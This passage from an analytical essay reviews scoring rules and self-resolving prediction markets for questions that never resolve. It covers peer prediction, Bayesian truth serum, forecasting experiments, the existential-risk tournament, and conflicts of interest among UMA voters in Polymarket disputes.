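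Waggoner and Chen also show that no payment scheme can guarantee answers more specific than common knowledge without some assumption about how people's information is related. And organisers cannot realistically rule out equilibria in which everyone ignores the evidence and gives a prearranged answer.

Lehmann describes reciprocal scoring as output agreement in groups. In his view, the group's median gives people more reason to use private information because it tends to be more accurate than one person's answer. That helps if forecasters expect the other group to report honestly. If they expect it to withhold what it knows, a large group doesn't solve the problem, since the averages in the pandemic example already came from one.

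### Paying for more than the common view

Some schemes elicit more than common knowledge by assuming that each person's opinion is some evidence of what others think. Suppose 10% of the papers submitted to a journal are good, and reviewers like 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should think it has a 31% chance of being good and a 38% chance of being liked by another reviewer. A reviewer who dislikes it should think the chance of another reviewer liking it is 22%. If the journal paid reviewers for agreeing, the one who liked the paper would expect to earn more by saying she disliked it.

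Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, call their solution peer prediction. The journal asks only whether each reviewer liked the paper, and uses the answer to forecast whether another reviewer will say the same paper was good enough to like. The forecast is 38% after "liked" and 22% after "disliked", and the journal scores it with a proper scoring rule. If the other reviewers are honest, a reviewer who liked the paper believes the figure is 38%. She wants the journal to enter 38%, so her best reply is to say honestly that she liked it. But the journal has to know the 10%, 80% and 20% in advance, and Lehmann doubts that organisers usually will.

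Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets around this by asking the reviewers for a second number. Each one gives an opinion and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

log(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The method also scores the predictions for accuracy. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) calls the high-scoring answers "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted.

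When a large number of honest reviewers read a good paper, 80% say they liked it. The reviewers who liked it predicted that 38% would, the rest predicted 22%, and the geometric mean of all the predictions is 34.3%. The answer "liked" therefore scores log(0.80/0.343), or 0.85. The other scores are calculated the same way, and the last column weights them by the 31% chance that the paper is good.

| Answer | Score if the paper is good | Score if the paper is bad | Expected score for a reviewer who liked it |
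|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Disliked | −1.17 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

The reviewer liked the paper, but she thinks it is probably bad and expects most of her colleagues to dislike it. She should still say she liked it, because she thinks liking it is more common than the other reviewers realise.

This relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, and there is a lot of evidence that they do. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students willing to wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus also gave higher estimates of how many others would agree to. The theory also assumes that people start from a common prior, that those with the same opinion make the same predictions, and that the crowd is large. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real surveys are unlikely to meet all these conditions, and that honesty is only one of the possible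 equilibria.

In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without knowing that a third were made up. People competing for a prize based on truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer made-up items than a control group, even when they could earn ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. But the experimenters had told them that honest answers score higher, without explaining the formula. Lehmann points out that this assurance alone could have produced the effect. He gives more weight to another of their experiments, in which participants received no such assurance but could see their scores. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up items as the survey went on.

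These experiments tested whether people report honestly, but a forecasting organiser needs more than honest reports. If a paper's fabricated data fools most of the reviewers, the truth serum rewards them for saying they liked it.

### A market that settles itself

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) try to bring the reference forecast closer to the truth. They reason that a forecast from someone who has seen much more evidence than you is a reasonable stand-in for the facts.

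1. It opens at a probability that everyone accepts as the starting point, say 50%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with a private signal and enters a single probability.
3. After every forecast, the organisers close the market with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 2%, the market attracts 50 forecasters on average.
4. The last forecast, *r*, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from *p* to *q* earns *r* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).
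5. The last few forecasters, say ten, receive a flat fee instead.

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if it ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. So forecasters profit by moving the market towards where better-informed people will eventually leave it.

Forecasters too close to the end get a flat fee because they could otherwise gain by lying. In an example from the paper, the market stands at 50%, and the next forecaster's signal will move her estimate to either 49% or 99%. She gets the weak signal, so her honest forecast is 49%. The person after her knows almost nothing and will believe whatever she enters. If that person's forecast decides her pay, she earns practically nothing by reporting 49% and about 0.64 by reporting 99%.

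Such a lie works less well when many informed people forecast after it. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how far a forecaster can expect the last forecast to be from her own belief, even if she lies. If every forecaster has a yes-or-no signal that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.94 × 0.8ⁿ, where *n* is the number of people who forecast after her. The limit is 0.10 for ten people and 0.011 for twenty. By making *n* large enough, the organisers can make honest reporting an equilibrium in which nobody expects to gain more than a tiny amount by lying.

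When the market closes at random, forecasters don't know whether they are among the last ten. If it has a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, each person answers with an 82% chance of being scored, even the one who turns out to be last. If the closing time were public, the last ten would know that their answers couldn't affect their pay, and everyone else's pay would depend on one of those answers.

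Forecasters could still agree to repeat a single number. Since the market pays only for changes, everyone after the first would earn nothing, whereas honest forecasters earn something on average. That makes copying less attractive but still possible, especially if research takes a lot of effort. Srinivasan and colleagues' model leaves out this effort, and they list an empirical test of the market as the most important next step.

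The proof also requires forecasters to be rational, indifferent to risk and known to share a common prior. Every signal must be at least slightly informative, and the signals must be independent given the truth, meaning that once you know the right answer, you can learn nothing more about one person's signal from anyone else's.

The independence condition is easy to violate. Suppose ten forecasters have signals that are each right 80% of the time, and all ten point to "yes". If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, so together they move the market from even odds to about a million to one. If all ten forecasters got their signal from the same news report, the odds should be just four to one. Forecasters who don't realise this will push the market close to certainty, and the payment rule will reward them for it, although the report is wrong one time in five.

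### Errors the whole crowd shares

Averaging more forecasts doesn't help with this kind of mistake. Write each person's signal as

signal = truth + shared bias + noise,

where the bias is the same for everyone and the noise is independent. Let the bias have variance *B* and the noise variance *N*. The average of *n* signals then has an expected squared error of *B* + *N*/*n*. A larger crowd shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

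If two panels of *n* people are drawn from the same population, their averages share the same bias. It cancels when the averages are compared, so the expected squared gap between them is 2*N*/*n*. The table shows the square roots of both quantities for panels estimating how many thousands of deaths a lockdown prevented, assuming standard deviations of 10 for the bias and 30 for the noise.

| People per panel | Typical error of a panel's average | Typical gap between two panels |
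|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

When each panel has 10,000 people, the panels agree almost perfectly but are still typically wrong by 10,000 deaths. No crowd with this bias, however large, can do better than nine people without it. Close agreement between large panels shows that little noise remains, but it doesn't measure the bias.

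A forecaster who discovers the bias has a reason to keep quiet. If both panels are about to say 50,000 and she alone knows that the true figure is 40,000, reciprocal scoring penalizes an honest answer for the full 10,000 difference from the other panel's. She could try to persuade the other panel, but a good design keeps the panels apart to prevent collusion.

Organisers can reduce the bias by recruiting people who rely on different sources and methods, and can look for it on questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues argue similarly that top forecasters, who have been well calibrated on many kinds of checkable question, needn't expect one another to be biased. That record is good evidence if forecasters use the same habits of thought on questions that can't be checked. It's weaker evidence for a question about what would have happened without a lockdown, because calibration on next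 month's case numbers doesn't test a forecaster's ideas about cause and effect.

### Manipulation

McCluskey, who reviewed Abramowicz's book, later explained how easily someone could manipulate a market that is never settled against the truth. If payouts depend on the market price at some moment, a trader who pushes up the price also pushes up the outcome. In an ordinary market, others can profit by betting against him and waiting for the facts. Here they have no reliable reward for correcting him, so he may be able to set the price at whatever level he likes.

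McCluskey considers the design by Srinivasan and colleagues an important improvement. If *M* of the *N* traders push in the same direction, the chance that one of them makes the final forecast is *M*/*N*, or 10% for five traders out of 50. A market that attracts many honest traders is therefore hard to manipulate.

However, manipulators can also mislead the honest forecasters who come after them. How much this matters depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the true answer is "no" and the other 45 traders have signals that are right 80% of the time. About 36 signals will point to "no" and nine to "yes", so it would take 27 false reports to cancel the honest traders' evidence, and five would have little effect. If the signals are right only 55% of the time, they will split about 25 to 20, and five false reports would cancel them. The market is easiest to manipulate on questions where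 the evidence is weak, which are often the ones people most want answered.

The flat fee also leaves room for manipulation, since a manipulator who happens to be among the last ten loses nothing by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several reference forecasts, which dilutes any single false one. Organisers could also reserve the final places for people they trust, they suggest. Reserving places would be a strong defence, but the organisers would again be relying on chosen judges.

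McCluskey doubts that traders will be honest if they are certain that the last forecast will settle the market. He is more comfortable when there is at least a small chance that the facts will settle it. He thinks such markets best suit questions on which evidence builds up without becoming conclusive. His example is a market in the spring of 2020 on whether a social media site should suppress claims that Covid-19 came from a laboratory leak. Traders today would probably give a wiser answer than traders could then, so it would have been worth paying people in 2020 to predict today's answer. He expects such a market to be pointless if nobody thinks later traders will know more than earlier ones.

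## Experiments that scored forecasters against other forecasters

When a payment rule rewards agreement, organisers can't predict from theory which of several equilibria people will settle on, so they need experiments. In the few that exist, a lot depends on whose forecasts serve as the standard, because matching a stronger, independent panel is a different task for forecasters from matching each other.

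### Predicting a stronger panel

Karger and colleagues ran the largest test of reciprocal scoring in June 2021. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded 195 who failed attention checks, rushed the survey or gave impossible answers, leaving 1,284. Everyone answered the same ten questions about 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York's Central Park and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. For each quantity, participants gave five figures, ranging from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one it had a 95% chance of falling below.

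Karger and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups and offered each group five $100 prizes. In the Brier group, the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they would go to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The control group would get its prizes by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters took the survey separately and competed to match the outcomes.

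The ten questions had different units, so Karger and colleagues converted the squared errors into standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower scores are better. A few very inaccurate forecasts pulled that average up, so the typical member of every group scored below zero.

| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
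| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecasts, the reciprocal and Brier groups performed about equally well, and both clearly did better than the control group. This doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well. On averages rather than medians, the Brier group was ahead by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.13, which is large compared with the Brier group's 0.18 lead over the control group.

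The Brier group did better when all five figures were scored together, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared gaps between each figure and the outcome, so a forecaster who entered the same best guess five times could expect a better score than one who honestly reported a wide range. Judging by group medians, the Brier group gave narrower ranges than the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two. Some of its advantage may therefore reflect narrower ranges rather than better judgment.

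The more important limitation is that, as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters rather than each other. They had reason to think the panel was better than they were, and it was in fact more accurate. The superforecasters also had their own incentive to get the facts right, and nothing the participants entered could affect the panel's forecasts. A participant who understood this would do best by trying to forecast the facts, so the experiment had very little circularity.

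The answers suggest that participants told to predict the expert panel mostly just tried to be accurate. If they had focused on the superforecasters rather than the events, we would expect their forecasts to be closer to the panel's. Yet the reciprocal group's median was closer to the panel's than the Brier group's was on only three of the ten questions. On new Covid-19 cases in India, for example, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, against 122,000 for the reciprocal group, 118,000 for the Brier group and 117,000 for the control group.

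This result is useful to an organiser who has a panel of this quality and can give it a reason to be accurate. It is weak evidence about a crowd that judges itself, or about questions where the panel's judgments will never be checked against the facts either.

Lehmann describes two other experiments that used an outside or pooled standard. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied unlikely events and found that scoring people against a combined forecast made them more accurate than not scoring them, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. Mandal and colleagues (2020) compared online workers' answers with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament, but every group of workers did worse than random guessing, and incentives can't do much for people who know nothing about the questions.

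### Two teams rank pandemic policies

The second study by Karger and colleagues came closer to mutual scoring. In the summer of 2020 they recruited two teams of a dozen strong forecasters and promised each person a bonus for coming close to the other team's median. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, first assuming no sudden change in policy and then assuming the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies. The difference between the two estimates was their estimate of how many lives the policy or bundle would save.

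Asking forecasters to suppose that the policy starts at once, with everything else unchanged, separates the policy's effect from the conditions that lead governments to adopt it. Otherwise, a forecaster who expects masks to save lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments tend to order masks when an epidemic is bad.

The forecasters worked alone for four days and then with their teammates for the rest of the two weeks. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The correlation between their rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relationship, was 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for deaths in 2021. In the teams' combined forecasts, a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with a forecast of more than 40,000 lives saved in 2020. A stay-at-home order ranked highest among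 single policies, followed by a ban on gatherings of more than ten people and a mask mandate. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 ranked near the bottom.

Karger and colleagues treat the convergence as a sign that the method gives stable results, and it does suggest little random noise. But the forecasters earned money by matching the other team and drew on the same published models, clinical research and news. Forecasters could also settle seven of the 78 possible comparisons by logic, without any research, because a ban on gatherings of more than ten people covers everything in a ban on gatherings of more than 50, and a bundle should normally save at least as many lives as any policy in it.

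One forecast, which assumed no sudden change in policy, could be checked against reported deaths. The median forecaster expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and another 317,000 by the end of September 2021. The error for 2020 alone was more than twice the number of lives that the best bundle was predicted to save. Comparing how well the teams' rankings matched would not have revealed this error.

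This mistake might not change the ranking, because the ranking depends on differences between forecasts. But if a policy prevents a certain share of deaths, and there were more deaths to prevent, the estimates of lives saved are probably too low.

In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average difference at 15%. Karger and colleagues call that minimal. But if it means 15% of the forecast number of deaths, the difference on a forecast of 280,000 would be 42,000, about as many lives as the best bundle would save. Forecasters who misreported all their answers by the same proportion would have distorted the policy effects much less.

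Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. Sharma and colleagues (2021), who studied 114 areas of Europe, found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the forecasts, as did the weak evidence for contact tracing in two other analyses. But the forecasters had ranked stay-at-home orders as the best single policy, while several studies found little evidence that they worked better than other measures. Karger and colleagues suggest that the mismatch is partly because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That explanation is reasonable, but the definitions also differed for policies where the results agreed, so the same caution applies to the matches.

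In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander offered another explanation for the mismatch. The study he considered the best, by Brauner and colleagues, estimated what a stay-at-home order adds once specific restrictions are already in place, while the forecasters estimated its total effect. Alexander also said that even a perfect match with that study wouldn't impress him much, because the forecasters might have found it and copied its results, as he would have done. They could have done so, since Karger and colleagues cite a 2020 version of the study as an example of existing research on the policies they chose. If both teams relied on it, their agreement would add no evidence beyond the study's own.

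### Participants who set each other's pay

*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) reports a small 2017 experiment on markets that settle at their own closing price. The researchers wanted to know whether traders would take a question at face value when only other traders' bets determined their pay. They thought traders would, because the question's content is the one thing every trader can be sure the others are looking at.

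Six people traded in ten rounds. In each round, they bet on the chance of drawing a black ball from a virtual urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportions. The researchers randomly assigned three people to a traditional market, which paid according to the true proportion, and three to a self-resolving market, which paid according to the final price. Once a minute, the traders learned the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. After five draws, the market closed at a random moment, so nobody could safely wait and place a large bet at the end.

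The self-resolving markets finished closer to the truth on average, with a mean squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the traditional markets. Most of that gap comes from the ninth round, in which 28% of the balls were black. The traditional market closed at 72% in that round, and the self-resolving market closed at 24%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the traditional ones. The traditional market was more accurate in six of the ten rounds.

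The results therefore don't establish that self-resolving markets are better, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams don't claim that they do. They describe the experiment as a case study and say it was too small for statistical comparisons. It does show that a self-resolving market can avoid collapsing into arbitrary guessing. If each trader saw five separate draws, someone who pooled all fifteen would have had an average squared error of about 0.010, which would mean that the self-resolving markets used most of the available information.

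An urn is a very favourable setting for this. The draws were honest and pointed to the same answer, and the traders had no earlier opinions about the urn and no reason to manipulate the price. The instructions also told them that the final price would represent the market's judgment in light of the draws, which may have encouraged them to rely on the draws. When the researchers phoned them two days later, only four of the six could clearly explain how the two kinds of market paid. One of those four said it wasn't clear what they could do except bet on the evidence and assume others were doing the same.

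That reasoning works when there is no other obvious number to agree on. In a market on whether a famous politician's policy saved lives, traders could coordinate on party loyalties, newspaper headlines or published estimates. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggest that even slight signs of manipulation might undo the habit of taking the question at face value, but they didn't test this.

Court and colleagues (2018) used a real subject, the box-office revenues of films. In a game called "Guess of Guesses", participants earned more for estimates closer to the group's median. According to Lehmann, they predicted revenues better than a random guesser would have. They were much more accurate on other questions where their pay depended on the actual revenues, but those questions may just have been easier. It also isn't clear how well the participants understood that they were guessing each other's guesses.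 Karger and colleagues note that the experiment had 167 participants and no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the incentive from what people already knew about films.

Gao and colleagues (2014), whose experiment Lehmann also reviews, found a much less encouraging result. Online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. Each worker received a private signal with two possible values and reported one of them, and the researchers showed what each of the four combinations of two workers' reports would pay. The workers soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers who received a fixed fee regardless of what they reported were more honest.

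Lehmann adds that the game made cheating unusually easy. The workers could see exactly what each combination paid and had many rounds to learn from each other. Honest reporting also took no effort, which helped the workers on a fixed fee. In a difficult forecasting task, people on a fixed fee might not bother to do the research.

Gao's results probably differed from the urn experiment's because the workers had an obvious alternative to the truth, and it paid better. The urn traders would have had to guess which false price the others would choose. An organiser deciding whether mutual scoring is safe should therefore ask how easily participants could find a profitable answer unrelated to the evidence, especially if they will answer many similar questions.

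### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Many of the questions ran to 2050 or 2100, too far ahead to pay forecasters for accuracy. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had published a plan for such tournaments, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They proposed pairing each long-run question with a second question about what other forecasters would say, so that forecasters could get feedback within days. They called this a "silver-standard" measure and said that people should trust it only where it proved useful, for example by predicting objective indicators.

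According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Only these predictions earned a reciprocal score. Participants could therefore report an unusual view of their own while predicting that most people would reject it, which avoids the main problem with paying people to agree. But the score gave them no direct reason to make their own forecast accurate.

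Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not change each other's views much in four months of discussion. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two teams in the pandemic study had come much closer together, perhaps partly because their forecasts had to match. Their questions were also less contentious, and both teams consisted of the same kind of forecaster.

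People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The table compares everyone's median forecasts with those of the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
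| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, top fifth | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts, top fifth | 3% | 0.24% |

If reciprocal scores reveal who is more accurate, this is a reason to lower our estimates of the risk, in the experts' case by a factor of more than ten, though that is a lot to infer from five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a long time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored better because they knew their colleagues, not because they had better judgment about the future.

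Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that participants who were most concerned about AI overestimated how concerned others were. That would lower their reciprocal scores even if they turned out to be right about AI. But it can't fully explain why the top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction well below their own group's median, because if people had simply repeated their own views, those with typical views would have scored best.

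By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They concerned the near future, so they don't test the long-run forecasts that the organisers scored reciprocally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, even though the superforecasters had been better at predicting other people's opinions.

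The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The group with the higher reciprocal scores therefore made the larger error, though four questions about the same trend are weak evidence about who will be right in 2100.

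The two groups also made mistakes in the same direction, underestimating AI progress and expecting green technology to advance much faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A reader who treated the rough agreement between two quite different groups as confirmation would have been badly misled.

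The median forecast still beat the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that it beat simply extending the existing trend. Accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to participants' views on long-term risk, so the accuracy results so far don't support either side of the argument about extinction. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also better at short-range forecasts, but it is unknown whether this carries over to long-range ones. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, just before the period for which the organisers used reciprocal scoring.

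## Prediction markets whose bettors vote on the outcome

The experiments used small prizes, and nobody running them stood to gain from a wrong answer. By contrast, Polymarket, a betting site, handled more than $33 billion in trades in 2025. Its traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When traders disagree about what happened, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer, and they are allowed to bet on the markets they judge.

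Osipovich and Kessler (2026) describe one such bet in the Wall Street Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. Garrick Wilhelm, from British Columbia, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Wilhelm read the rules differently, but the decision was up to the token holders, most of whom are anonymous.

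### From proposal to vote

UMA's system accepts an answer unless somebody objects. Tarun Kota's thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, and Devor's 2026 investigation for Barron's, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, describe the steps.

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond as collateral.
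2. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
3. After a first challenge, someone makes a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to a vote.
4. Token holders stake their tokens and vote by secret ballot, with one vote per token. This takes two to four days, during which they argue on the chat platform Discord and trading on Polymarket continues.
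5. The winning answer settles the market. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to voters on the winning side.

The last step makes each vote a forecast of the other votes. *Accord* (2026) gives a simple version of the payoff, in which a voter with *h* tokens gains *δh* for siding with the majority and loses *δh* for opposing it. If she thinks the majority will say "yes" with probability *q*, whatever she does, then voting "yes" earns her on average

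*qδh* − (1 − *q*)*δh* = *δh*(2*q* − 1).

Voting "no" earns the same amount with the opposite sign, so she should vote "yes" whenever *q* is above one half. Her own view of the event doesn't appear in the formula. She could be 90% sure that the event never happened and still do better by voting "yes" if she gives a "yes" majority a 60% chance.

*Accord* argues that on objective questions this guessing leads voters to the truth, because everyone expects everyone else to give the true answer. That is probably right when the facts are plain, but honest voting is only one possible equilibrium. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large token holders visibly back a wrong answer early on. A secret ballot offers limited protection against this when voters can announce their choices on Discord.

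A voter who has also bet on the market has another motive. Suppose she has $20,000 in tokens, the penalty is 1%, and she is 90% sure that the majority will say "no". Switching her vote from "no" to "yes" costs her $320 on average. If she also owns 10,000 "yes" shares but has only a one in 1,000 chance of swinging the result, the switch adds an average of $10 to the value of her bet, so she still does better by voting "no".

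The rule that penalizes voters in the minority is weakest against those who could do the most damage, the voters with enough tokens to decide the result. Such a voter can make his own shares pay out, and he is never penalized because he is always in the majority.

### How many voters have bets

In May 2026, two newspapers used public blockchain records to match UMA votes with Polymarket bets. The Journal linked at least 60% of the past year's active voters directly to Polymarket accounts, according to Benzinga's *Polymarket's Rough Weekend* (2026). The Journal also found that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer, and that in most disputes the ten largest wallets had more than half of the voting power (Chepkova, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, 2026).

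Barron's drew a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote over four months. In 36 of them, Devor found voters with active bets on the market they were judging, and in every case they had voted the way they bet.

One in five is far below 36 in 50, or 72%. Luck in the sampling can't explain the gap, because a sample like that one suggests a true share between about 58% and 83%. The Journal's disputes may have included challenges that never led to a vote, but this would account for the whole gap only if about 28% of disputes reached one. The Journal counted some 1,150 disputes in 2026 by mid-May, which would imply about 320 votes, fewer than the 354 Barron's counted in March alone.

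More likely, the two newspapers used different standards for linking a voting wallet to a betting account, or for deciding which bets counted as a stake. Barron's covered only a recent period and the Journal covered a year, so the counts may also differ because voters started betting more. Either count could be too low, because a voter can bet from a wallet that nobody has linked to them.

Honest voting would produce much of the perfect match between votes and bets in Barron's sample, even though the match looks damning. Someone who believes an event didn't happen will bet "no" and vote "no". Others may decide how to vote first and buy shares afterwards, since trading stays open. We might still expect a few voters to have bet wrongly before the event and then voted against their own bets, although they could also have sold their shares before voting. Comparing the votes of bettors and non-bettors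 in the same market, counting only bets placed before the event, would be more informative.

Polymarket told Barron's that the threat of losing tokens strongly discourages people from voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. This is a fair answer for small voters on clear questions. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the votes Barron's had identified were too small to change any result. That may be true of the totals, but it leaves out any effect that voters with bets have on other voters.

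A voter known as "Scout", who admitted to regularly betting on disputes he helped decide, told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons" without one. His group, UMA.rocks, had removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He has a point about expertise, since the people who know a market's rules best are often the ones who trade it.

Polymarket also points out that only 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote over twelve months. Independent data are consistent with a figure of that size. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposals up to September 2026, or 0.20%, though not every dispute ends in a vote. Many disputes are also routine. In the data behind *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, more than half of the challenges concerned proposals submitted too early.

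A low dispute rate is only limited reassurance, because it averages over huge numbers of markets, such as those on sports results, where there is nothing to argue about. Some traders may also let a bad proposal stand because they expect to lose the vote. The contested markets can also be large. Briefs (2026), summarising a Bloomberg analysis, reports that the 230 contracts contested in April 2026 had a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion.

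### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Trading reached about $7 million in a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would accept an American mineral deal by the end of the month. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes" as the outcome, others challenged it, and the token holders voted "yes". *The Oracle Is Not Enough* uses the case to show that public evidence can't protect a market if the vote goes wrong, because the rules define the winning vote as the correct answer. The headline of Jakobson's article, *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, attributes the result to a single large token holder.

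Anyone who can control a vote can profit by betting on the wrong answer. Once the answer is clearly "no", "yes" shares might sell for two cents. An attacker who buys 100,000 of them for $2,000 and forces a "yes" result collects $100,000. UMA relies on such attacks costing more than they earn, partly because a corrupted vote should lower the value of the attacker's own tokens. But that loss has no fixed relation to the size of the bet, and it doesn't compensate the cheated traders.

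Voting power is also fairly concentrated and cheap. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result. In May 2026 the token sold for about 51 cents, 98% below its peak, and all the tokens together were worth about $46 million. Buying millions of them would push the price up, but if a successful attack pushed it back down, the next attack would be cheaper.

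The voters got a fact wrong on the mineral deal, but it is harder to say they did in the market on whether President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts that market's trading volume at over $200 million. Zelenskyy wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds* reports that the BBC, the New York Post and other outlets called the outfit a suit. Some traders said it wasn't one because it lacked features such as a tie or matching pieces. The final answer was "no".

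The dispute was over what "suit" meant in the contract, not what Zelenskyy was wearing, and the voters' reading may have been defensible. The more serious problem is that so few people chose it. According to The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*, fewer than ten holders supplied nearly all of the roughly 18 million tokens staked in the dispute, and three addresses supplied over 70%. Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. Either way, traders who wanted to predict the payout had to predict how a few voters would interpret "suit".

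Similar disputes keep arising. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement was "permanent".

Another market from 2026 shows how far a price can move without news about the event. Bettors had about $12 million at stake on whether President Trump would talk to Chinese President Xi Jinping in March. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. On 29 March, a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on Discord, and the price of "yes" climbed as high as 96.5 cents. Polymarket then declared there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds flipped, and the market settled as "no".

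The 96.5% was a forecast of the vote, but a newspaper reader would have taken it to mean that the call had almost certainly taken place. *Price as Focal Point* describes this confusion. Dozens of voters switched, as we would expect if they were afraid of ending up in the minority, or if they sincerely thought that Polymarket was the best authority on its own rules.

Polymarket has at least once refunded traders because it believed a vote was wrong. Its rival Kalshi decides all disputes itself, which makes one company accountable but requires traders to trust it.

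### Paying arbiters to vote against their bets

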